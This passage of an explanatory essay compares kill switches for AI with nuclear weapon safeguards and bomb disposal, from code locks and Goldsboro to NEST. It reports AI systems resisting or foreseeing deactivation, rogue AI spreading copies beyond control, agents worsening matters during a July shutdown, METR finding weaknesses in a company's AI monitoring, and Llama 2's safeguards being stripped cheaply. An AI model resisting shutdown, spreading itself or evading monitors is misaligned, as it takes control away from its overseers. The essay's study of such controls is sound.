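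Backups and graduated measures are the best reply to this objection. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models. The decision to shut down a model is easier if a hospital can switch to another one or work without one for a day. But the hospital has to pay for that ability long before it needs it, and the backup must not depend on the same servers.

Companies also have reasons not to use a switch they already have. "The incentives are just not aligned," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall, because a shutdown costs a company money and helps its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but a company that shuts down a system early loses money immediately to avoid a disaster that might not have happened, and nobody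 can prove afterwards that the shutdown was needed.

An outside authority can overcome some of this reluctance, as the June order showed. Companies can also decide in advance when they will stop, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

### WannaCry and copies on other people's machines

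All these measures assume that somebody controls the computers. Papernot described a case in which nobody does because an AI has spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. People would have to stop all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device".

Defenders have to remove all the copies at the same time because any that survive multiply. Suppose a worm doubles its copies every hour and defenders remove 99% of them in one sweep. The remaining 1% will grow back to the original number in under seven hours unless the defenders have also closed the weakness that let the worm in.

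A worm called WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on Windows computers and displayed a demand for money to restore them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England.

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered it for about $10, as he often did to track how malicious software was spreading. He learned only afterwards that the worm quit whenever it got a response from the domain, so registering it had stopped most new infections.

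Hutchins stopped a program he did not fully understand, but only because its creators had left a way to do so, perhaps by mistake. Like any stop command, the method failed where the signal could not get through, so the worm kept running on computers that could not reach the domain. Files it had already encrypted stayed encrypted, and other versions soon appeared without the check. Hutchins and his colleagues had to keep the domain running while attackers tried to knock it offline. The more lasting remedy was a Windows update that Microsoft had released two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

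### Easy locally, nearly impossible globally

Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable". He thought local measures could have been enough for the AI incidents so far, but that doing the same globally would be "an almost impossible thing to do". The contrast is right, though many cases fall between the two. In July, OpenAI controlled all the computers it needed to stop and still took ten days to find the last copy.

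*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Governments could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area. They could try to shut down the internet, or they could release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer chose options that one country could, in principle, carry out quickly on its own.

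None of the three looks dependable, and all could do people great harm. A pulse would damage hospitals' computers as well as the rogue AI's. The internet consists of many separate networks with no central switch, and the people fighting the AI would need the internet too. A hunting program would have to spread and act with little supervision, so its makers would also need a reliable way to stop it. The paper is a preliminary study of an event that has never happened, but it gives governments good reason to concentrate on keeping an AI from spreading.

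They would also have to know what they were fighting. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. Even the owner of the agents can find this difficult, as OpenAI did in July.

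## Nuclear weapons: code locks and missiles that cannot be recalled

A nuclear weapon is almost always inactive, so the people who control it have worked mainly on preventing it from being activated. Their best-known safeguard is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents the weapon from being armed without the correct code. A kill switch would stop a weapon after it had been activated, but the United States does not have one for a nuclear missile in flight.

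### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, and should never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, according to the defense magazine War on the Rocks. The two demands conflict because almost anything that makes it harder for a madman to fire a weapon also makes it harder for a soldier with a lawful order to do so.

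Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from a missile base, explains two US Air Force terms. "Positive control" means being able to launch when the president orders it, whatever the obstacles, and "nuclear surety" means being able to prevent any launch the president has not ordered. Launching a Minuteman III missile takes votes from two separate crews of two people each. A single crew cannot block a launch, because other crews can override it.

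Voting can serve both demands at once. Suppose there are five crews, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of going rogue and a one in ten chance of being out of action when a real order comes. If any one crew could launch, the chance of an unauthorized launch would be about one in 2,000. If all five had to vote, a lawful order would fail 41% of the time. If two votes are enough, the chance that at least two crews go rogue is about

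10 × 0.0001² = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. The chance that fewer than two crews can answer a real order is

0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.00046

or about one in 2,200. These figures hold only if nothing affects the crews together. A forged order good enough to fool one crew would probably fool the others.

### Before there were locks

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army's chief of staff learned that a third bomb would soon be ready. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reproduces his handwritten reply, which forbade its use on Japan "without express authority from the President". The bomb would not be ready until after 17 August, which left about a week for the order to reach everyone.

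In 1948 President Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Nothing on the weapons would have stopped such an officer, so Truman left them with a civilian agency. This became impractical once the military wanted weapons ready to use at short notice.

By about 1960, American nuclear weapons stood ready on allied airfields. At one airfield in Germany, visiting inspectors found a German pilot in the cockpit of a plane loaded with them. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, the sentry said he would shoot him.

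### The order of 1962

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to put locks on all the nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, whether for American or allied use. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records the decision and includes advice from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, each technically harder than the one before: stopping a single "psychotic", meeting the legal and political requirement for American control, preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without authorization in a crisis or battle, and making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought existing precautions went some way toward the first aim, and that no lock then available could fully achieve the last.

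He also priced five programs. The smallest would have cost $2.9 million and covered only some missiles and allied aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost $23.4 million and be complete by August 1964.

A locked weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from headquarters. Wiesner answered that commanders could keep the code at any level they liked. In an emergency they could even give it to the American custodian in the field, and so "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". This made the locks easier for the military to accept, but it also meant they would protect a weapon only while the code was kept somewhere else.

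Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the public record of the locks, argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) that Kennedy's government introduced them mainly because it worried about allies who had American weapons, and about weapons near the West German border that an invading army might capture within days. A desperate junior officer there might also have fired one without permission. France had already set off one of its own nuclear devices in Algeria, nominally as a test, to keep it away from rebellious generals. Bellovin says Congress would never have accepted the locks if their main purpose had been to restrain rogue American generals.

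Judging by Wiesner's figures, Bellovin's distinction seems a little too sharp. Locks for the weapons assigned to allied forces would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half of Kennedy's program was for weapons assigned to American forces. An enemy could have captured those too, but Wiesner listed unauthorized use by American troops as a separate concern.

Wiesner recommended designing a better lock into every future weapon. Bellovin explains that the location matters because a permissive action link, as part of the weapon, goes wherever the weapon goes, whereas a control on a missile does not protect a warhead that someone has removed from it. Only people who know a weapon's design and have it in their workshop can build such a lock into it.

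The designers were confident in the locks, and one said that bypassing a lock should be about as complex as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. In 1987 Feaver and Peter Stein reported a belief that even experts with a national laboratory's skills and a set of drawings could not detonate one of the newer weapons without its code. Nobody outside the government can check this. An admiral had made a weaker claim, that the locks made an unauthorized detonation less likely.

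Installing the locks took much longer than planned. In 1974, ten years after the program should have been complete, two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, fought each other. The US defense secretary then learned that many of the smaller American weapons still had no locks. Installing the remaining locks took another two years.

### Goldsboro, 1961

Code locks are meant to prevent unauthorized use, and preventing accidents takes other safeguards. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each as powerful as four million tons of TNT, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified documents.

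The crew normally had to take deliberate action to arm the bombs, but the breakup of the aircraft triggered some of the steps. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes an investigation by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The first bomb came down by parachute, went through most of its arming sequence and landed intact. It did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe". The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so its arming sequence did not get as far. The impact with the ground turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but damaged it too badly to work.

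People have disagreed ever since about how close the first bomb came to exploding. The Air Force said at the time that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*. Parker Jones, the head of Sandia's weapons safety department, wrote in 1969 that one simple switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe", as Connecticut Public (2013) reports. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion.

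Jones's version fits the documents best. The switch worked as its designers intended, though McNamara made it sound like pure luck. But the Air Force was wrong to say there was no danger, because the switch was the last safeguard left and the second bomb showed that a crash could move it. Switches of the same type had also failed in other incidents.

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, had called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate controls had to operate before a weapon could detonate. If each control failed once in 100 accidents, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million accidents. But if a crash always defeated three of them together, the chance would be one in 100. This is another case of common-cause failure, because an aircraft breaking up can easily defeat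 several controls at once.

In the late 1960s a safety review set a limit of one in a million a year for the chance of an accidental detonation anywhere in the arsenal. With 10,000 or more weapons, that meant about one in ten billion a year for each weapon. No one can confirm a probability that small from experience. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that for some kinds of accident they could not even calculate how unsafe a weapon was. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for many years, later wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

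Stevens also recalled explaining a new safety device to the Air Force. His colleagues had called it a "goofproofer", and the officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on them until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missiles eventually got a control that required a code, which was reportedly set to 00000000.

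The claim comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) begins with a conversation in which Blair asked McNamara what he believed about the locks on these missiles in the 1960s. Blair (2015) explained that until 1977, crews had to check that a panel in their control center read 00000000 before they could launch. There are 100 million possible eight-digit codes, but this one could not lock out any crew because they all knew it.

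The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair replied by citing the Air Force's own documents, including a 1973 manual that says the switches on the panel should be at eight zeros "under normal conditions." This does not rule out crews entering a different code before a launch, but he points out that their launch checklist had no step for doing so. That step first appeared in a manual dated March 1978.

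The official history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and missiles, supports Blair's account even more strongly. It describes a 1977 program to end the control centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the code from them. The centers must therefore have held the code before then, so whatever its digits were, the crews had not needed a code from anyone else to unlock their missiles.

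SAC made the change so that one member of each crew could sleep on duty. To save money, it wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often. With only one person awake, SAC needed a technical control to replace the second person's oversight. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) instead attributes the change to Blair, who raised the alarm in Congress. Both may have contributed, but SAC's history, written the following year, is better evidence of its motives.

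Bellovin mainly objects that Blair's 2004 note confuses two systems. The zeros belonged to a "use control system", which governs the launch of a missile, and not to a permissive action link inside a weapon. The story is therefore not evidence that the locks on weapons in Europe were a sham, but it does show that an organization can install a lock and leave it open if it fears delay more than misuse. Bellovin was not surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction might block a launch the president had ordered. He adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted them.

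### Preventing a start and stopping a process

A locked weapon is fail-safe in one respect, because it stays inert without the code. Nobody has to notice a problem, decide to act, or get a signal through in time. But once someone has unlocked and launched the weapon, the lock cannot stop it. A kill switch has to stop a process that is already under way, such as a running AI model.

SAC had few ways to stop a missile after it was unlocked but before it left the silo. Blair writes that when instruments wrongly indicated that a missile was about to launch itself, crews parked a truck on top of the silo. They hoped that if the lid slid open, the truck would fall in and crush the missile.

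After launch, the options depend on what carries the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a bomber can return to base without releasing its weapons. A land-based missile reaches its target in about 30 minutes, and its engines run for only the first three. Once the president has authorized the launch, nobody can recall the missile or destroy it in flight. The same is true of missiles launched from American submarines.

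### The proposal to destroy missiles after launch

Test missiles have long carried explosives, much like those on the launch companies' rockets, that a safety officer can set off by radio to destroy the missile in flight. In 1990 Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed fitting nuclear missiles in service with a similar system, in case one was launched by accident or without authorization.

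Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that the United States had already promised to try to stop a missile launched without authorization. Its 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union required each country to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" any of its nuclear weapons involved in such an incident. But Frankel found no sign that the government had deployed, or even officially studied, any means of doing this to a missile in flight.

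Frankel's system would detect the launch, alert a control center, let the authorities decide, send the destruct signal and inform the other countries concerned. Apart from the last step, this is close to the sequence for stopping any machine. The target country might see the missile coming and, with only minutes to decide, fire back before it landed. Frankel therefore thought the other side had to be able to see that the weapon was gone, so quietly disarming the warhead would not be enough.

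The military's main objection was that an enemy might learn to send the same signal. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command (SAC), as warning that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a way to "dud" the weapon. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, SAC refused to put such devices on its operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might detonate all the missiles in midflight.

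Frankel replied that an enemy with 100 attempts at about four billion possible codes would have roughly a one in 43 million chance of guessing the right one. Theft was a more serious danger, and he conceded that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate places, so that a spy could not steal enough of them to disarm the country. Leaders could also turn off the destruct system once they had irrevocably decided to go to war.

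Giving each missile its own code addresses the worst part of the objection. If each of 1,000 missiles had a one in 1,000 chance of losing its code to a spy, the country would lose one missile on average and could still retaliate. If all 1,000 shared one code with the same chance of being stolen, the average loss would be the same, but the country would have a one in 1,000 chance of losing every missile at once. A country that relies on retaliation should worry much more about the second case. Turning the system off in a real war would reduce the risk further, but would add another control that someone could misuse or operate by mistake.

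The effect on leaders is harder to predict. Both superpowers were thought to have plans to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads landed. Frankel pointed out that a destruct system would give them about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. But a president who expected to be able to cancel a launch might order one more readily, and the other side would see the missiles coming and might not wait to find out whether they would be destroyed. Frankel acknowledged that a leader might "play chicken" in this way, but thought that 40 years of nuclear history made it unlikely. That history is weak evidence, because no leader in those years had been able to destroy a missile after launching it.

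Retired submarine commanders disliked the idea of a destruct system for the more practical reason that it might make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They opposed permissive action links even more strongly, and the Navy's weapons at sea still lacked them in 1990. If forced to choose, the commanders somewhat preferred the destruct system because it would not stop a commander from firing. The Navy has since added a coded control to its submarines.

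In 2001 Sam Nunn, a former senator, proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles. He argued that this would protect against accidental and unauthorized launches better than missile defenses, and for less money (Cole 2001, *Strategic Weapons*). In March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan, though it was not a nuclear attack.

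The American position has not publicly changed. The Air Force plans to start replacing the Minuteman III with a new missile, the Sentinel, in the early 2030s, and originally intended the Sentinel to serve until 2075. The Congressional Research Service discusses the Sentinel's cost, its delays and whether the country needs it, but mentions no plan to add a way to destroy the missile after launch.

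## Bombs of unknown design, and whether AI is like them

On 26 August 1980, men pretending to deliver a copying machine left a bomb in a metal box at Harvey's Resort Hotel, a casino near Lake Tahoe in Nevada, with a note demanding $3 million. Specialists had to disable a device that a stranger had built to resist them, whereas American engineers could build code locks into their own nuclear weapons because they had designed the weapons themselves. Although the bomb was conventional, it changed how the US government prepared for a nuclear one.

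### Thirty hours outside the box

Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two American nuclear security officials, recounted the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The writer of the note told the bomb squad not to move the box. "This bomb can never be dismantled or disarmed without causing an explosion," he warned, adding that not even its creator could do it. He promised, in return for the money, to explain how to make the box safe to remove.

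The responders could not check any of this. The warning might have been a bluff to protect the ransom, and they had little reason to trust an extortionist's promise. The FBI arranged a fake payment to try to catch him, but the handover failed, according to Tahoe Quarterly's *The Man Behind the Bomb*. The FBI identified the maker, John Birges, only after the explosion. Tahoe Daily Tribune's *Trail of clues led authorities to Harvey’s casino bombers* recounts that one clue was a van's license plate, which a motel owner's wife had written down the night before the delivery.

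Specialists from the FBI, the armed forces and a federal nuclear emergency team studied the box from the outside for more than 30 hours. Tilden and Boyd call it easily the most complex homemade bomb that anyone had found in the United States. The team cleared the casino and nearby buildings, then tried to disable the bomb remotely. The attempt set it off, and the explosion demolished a large part of the hotel. Clifton reported 35 years later that nobody was hurt.

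Birges had been right about that attempt, though another method might have worked. The responders had noticed the danger, decided to act and reached the device, but their attempt to disarm it set it off. The shutdown button at Chernobyl may likewise have caused the accident it was meant to prevent.

Their decision was still reasonable. With everyone out of the area, a failed attempt would destroy only a building that the bomb might well have destroyed anyway, so even a modest chance of success made it worth trying. The evacuation was the part of the plan that worked, and it required no knowledge of the bomb's design. But no team could clear a large city in 30 hours, so with a nuclear bomb almost everything would depend on the attempt to disarm it.

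### The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

The nuclear specialists at Harvey's belonged to what is now the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, or NEST. The government created it after a botched response in 1974 to an extortionist who threatened to set off a nuclear weapon in Boston unless he received $200,000. The scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and the scientists had no power drills for fitting radiation detectors into their rented vans.

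NEST belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to its official page, NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*, the team searches for nuclear devices and helps to render them safe, responds to accidents with American weapons, and advises on protecting the public from radiation. Its members flew over the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979 and went to Japan after the Fukushima accident.

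The team relies on people who already know a great deal about bombs. The NNSA lists "specialized knowledge" of American nuclear weapons, improvised ones and "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material. Another NNSA page, *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, describes an office that also studies the weapons of states that recently acquired them, and weapons that a state has lost control of. Most of NEST's members are volunteers from the national laboratories. Responders at the scene can send images of a device to weapons experts at the laboratories and get advice while they work.

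Tilden and Boyd describe the team as "fundamentally an advisory organ", which gives scientific advice to the people in charge. Since 2018 it has also trained and equipped FBI teams in more than a dozen cities to disable a device themselves, because specialists might not arrive in time.

Before anyone touches a device, the specialists look for what they call "penalties", features that will set it off if someone tries to disarm it. Jack Doyle, an early technical director of NEST, thought that any terrorists able to build a nuclear bomb would be "smart enough to protect it". The team therefore practises on mock devices whose defenses it does not know beforehand.

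Neither of the NNSA's pages explains how the team would disable a device or how often it expects to succeed. The agency has good reason to keep this secret, since a bomb maker could use the answers. But people outside the government cannot tell whether the odds of success are nine in ten or one in ten, and perhaps nobody knows them well. Tilden and Boyd's history of the team includes hoaxes, false alarms and accidents, but no real terrorist nuclear bomb.

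Exercises can also make success look more likely than it is. In Mirage Gold, a 1994 exercise in New Orleans with more than 800 participants, responders found and disabled two mock nuclear devices. Charles Beers, the Energy Department official in charge, later wrote that the organizers had run it to "stack the deck" and achieve "unrealistic success". They had placed equipment nearby in advance and leaked the location of a device. Even so, the responders failed to recognise drawings of part of one bomb, and those drawings could have been critical to disabling it.

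### Three weeks later in Arkansas

On 18 September 1980, an Air Force technician in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which pierced the missile's fuel tank. Early the next morning the fuel exploded and threw the warhead out of the silo into a ditch about 30 meters away. The nine-megaton warhead was more than twice as powerful as each bomb dropped at Goldsboro, but its safety devices prevented a nuclear explosion.

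The military team was ready to pull the warhead out of the ditch. Scientists from the government's weapon accident group, now part of NEST, insisted on checking its condition first, and the team's commander grumbled that "these eggheads" should get out of the way. The scientists checked the warhead and confirmed that it was safe to move.

Both teams examined a dangerous object from outside before acting. But the scientists in Arkansas knew what the inside of the warhead should look like, and its designers had tried to keep it from exploding by accident. Birges had built his bomb to explode if anyone interfered with it. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered, but they suggest that a designer's intentions may matter as much as the responders' knowledge.

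### Needing every part, or only one trigger

According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials often compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons and look for lessons in everything from the Manhattan Project to deterrence theory. A narrower version of the comparison is that if specialists can lock or disable something as complicated as a nuclear weapon, people should be able to do the same to an AI.

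One reason people might be able to disable a bomb of unknown design is that complicated devices are easy to spoil. A nuclear explosion requires many things to happen correctly and in the right order, so someone might prevent it by disrupting one of them without understanding the rest. People can likewise stop a large AI model in several ways, because it needs working processors, electricity, cooling and usually a network.

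But a bomb may also have several independent triggers, and it needs only one of them to work. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of dealing successfully with each of four items, and that the chances are independent. If the bomb needs all four to explode, the chance that the team fails to stop it is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If the four are triggers, any of which can set it off, the chance that the team fails is

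1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. The team is equally skilled in both cases. A real bomb can combine the two arrangements, and people looking at it from outside may not know which parts are which.

Cutting the power to a hosted model is closer to removing a part the machine needs. It does not normally set anything off, and none of the AI shutdowns of 2026 is known to have done so. But even well-meaning designers can build something like a trigger into software, such as a system that automatically starts a new copy of a program when one stops.

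A bomb squad often has to interfere with the bomb's mechanism, but an AI's operators can usually leave the model alone and disconnect the computers it runs on. Changing a program is riskier than cutting its power, as Knight Capital found.

### What a waiting bomb does not need

The most useful difference between a hosted AI model and a bomb is that the model needs electricity and processors for every word it produces, while a bomb carries the energy for its explosion inside it. Cutting off the electricity to a building does nothing to a bomb in the lobby. Nicolas Papernot, who was not comparing AI with bombs, told the news agency AFP that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it computing power.

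The best argument that people can stop an AI therefore rests on a difference between AI and bombs. To shut down a data center, operators need control of its power and machines, and a plan for the hospitals and businesses that use it, but they don't need the skill of a bomb squad.

This advantage shrinks as models need less hardware. By 2024, a well-known image generator could run on a phone, though slowly, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Cutting off a model's power is much harder when it runs on thousands of phones whose owners want to keep the model.

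### How much the specialists know

NEST's work on bombs of unknown design is poor evidence that people can stop AI models they do not understand, because NEST draws on the laboratories' knowledge of weapons and tries to learn as much as possible about a device before touching it. The specialists knew least about the bomb at Harvey's, and they failed to disarm it.

AI models are harder to understand than bombs. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology because mistakes with either may be catastrophic and irreversible, but it says modern AI systems are often "black boxes" whose behavior can surprise the people who study them.

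This ignorance matters very little if the operators cut off all the computers a model runs on. It matters much more if they want to know whether the model is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown, or whether it has left anything running elsewhere. It also matters if they want to remove one dangerous ability and keep the rest of the model working, which is more like repairing a bomb than disabling it.

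### A lock on the start switch

People can also build locks into AI systems before anything goes wrong. Sastry and colleagues discuss having several parties, which might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body, share control of the "start switch" for training the riskiest models. The AI chips would start a job only after every party had approved it with a digital signature. As a precedent, the paper cites permissive action links, which it describes as requiring several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon.

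Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. They also differ on which of the paper's proposals they favor. They do not say that AI already has such a lock, or that it should have one now.

The votes of Minuteman crews are a closer parallel than the code lock, because the parties would be judging a request and not just supplying a code. Suppose three parties must all approve a training run. Each independently recognises a dangerous run 70% of the time and wrongly refuses a harmless one 10% of the time. A dangerous run gets past all three with probability

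0.3³ = 0.027

or about 3%. But the chance that at least one of them blocks a harmless run is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

or about 27%. The first figure is also too optimistic if the parties all rely on the same description from the company. A danger missing from that description could get past all of them at once, which would be a common-cause failure. Sastry and colleagues point out that the parties need enough information to decide well, but that some of it may be too sensitive to share. They also warn that a veto can give each party that holds one enormous power over new technology.

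Like a code lock, this scheme prevents a process from starting but does not stop one already under way. It could do both if the parties had to renew their approval during the run, since their signature would then act as a keep-alive signal. The paper also considers similar licenses for chips. Besides the dangers Nvidia raised, it notes that a misaligned AI might itself use the mechanism to disable computers that people depend on.

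Companies can already put a simpler lock on an agent by controlling its access to other systems. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. An operator can use it to stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. In one respect this is better than a lock on a weapon, because the operator can withdraw permission while the agent is working. MuleSoft, which sells the product, says the order to stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but the lock covers only systems that require those credentials.

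Locks inside an open-weight model are much weaker than permissive action links, which their designers thought even experts would struggle to bypass. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which researchers removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open-weight model, for $200 with one processor. Meta had invested in making the model safe, but anyone with a copy could train it further. The comparison with a code lock works for a model that stays on its owner's computers, where the owner controls both the model and the lock.

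### Chips and uranium

Another version of the comparison concerns the materials needed to build each technology. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments can control computing power as they controlled uranium. It claims that a cap on computing power would halt only the most dangerous work and leave 99% of useful AI development unaffected.

Sastry and colleagues set out the parallel in more detail. A country that wants a uranium bomb has to mine the ore, process it and enrich it, which means raising the share of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. A company that wants a powerful AI model has to obtain advanced chips and train the model on them. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can monitor them. They note that the match is inexact, because a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself.

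Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the goods on an international list of nuclear-related exports has between six and 59 manufacturers. Data-center AI chips also made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, by the paper's estimate. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material.

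The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model has been trained. Someone who steals a description of a nuclear weapon often still needs the material and the skill to build one, but a stolen or published set of parameters is the finished model. Sastry and colleagues conclude that someone with moderate expertise could use it without paying for the training, and that nuclear proliferation has no obvious equivalent. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* similarly contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models that "spread cheaply" after release.

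Better training methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a cap on computing power that stops a dangerous model one year may not stop an equally capable one a few years later. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at anything like that rate. Controls on chips can give people time to prepare, but they cannot recall a model that has already spread.

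### A device that answers back

A bomb maker can anticipate the people who will try to disarm the bomb, but the design stays the same once the bomb is in place. The box at Harvey's did not change its defenses during those 30 hours. A capable AI agent could notice what its operators were doing and respond, and it could respond differently if they tried again. Even agents that are not trying to avoid a shutdown can make matters worse while people decide what to do, as OpenAI's did on 19 July.

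*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, gives the same reason as Russell why an advanced AI might resist deactivation. It adds the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent AI would foresee an attempt to disable it and act first. It also warns that a decentralized AI might have "no central switch to flip".

Bostrom's argument is about machines more capable than today's. RTL Today reports that Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Australia, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. He considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and in practice for a centralized system that its operator fully controls, but much harder at the two decentralized levels, where AI programs can act on other software and machines. This warning about decentralized systems doesn't depend on any intention on the AI's part, since people can decentralize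 a system for ordinary business reasons.

An AI's ability to answer can also help the people stopping it. Unlike a bomb, an agent might stop when asked and list the jobs it has left running. Operators should ask, because it takes almost no effort, but they should cut off access without waiting for the reply and should not assume that the list is complete.

### An emergency team for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of articles that make the comparison, finds that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. People can take concepts from it and learn what not to do. Copying a nuclear policy requires a much closer resemblance. The articles mention, among other differences, that AI is software, that it is progressing unusually fast, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.

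That last difference would matter to anyone creating an equivalent of NEST for AI. The American government can call on the laboratories that designed its weapons. For AI, the people with comparable knowledge work for the companies that trained the model and those that own the data centers. An emergency team would have to arrange access to them in advance, along with the authority to act on what they said. ControlAI describes its proposed kill switch as less a physical switch than a set of procedures, which fits this need for advance planning.

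Such a team could also copy NEST's practice of working against defenses it has not seen. METR has already tried a version of this. According to Axios, it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI and found several weaknesses unknown to the company, some of which have since been fixed. Mirage Gold is a reason to let outsiders design these tests and to keep staff from learning in advance where the problems will be.

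Even a single device can be hard to find. In 1958 the crew of a damaged American bomber dropped a hydrogen bomb into the sea off Georgia, and searchers still have not found it. After the attacks of September 2001, a report of a stolen nuclear weapon led to a search of New York that lasted almost four years and found nothing. Michael Vermeer told Hall that existing security tools could isolate or contain an AI system, as long as the defenders know where it is running. Unlike a bomb squad, which has usually found the whole weapon once it finds the bomb, a team that finds one copy of a model still has to check for others.
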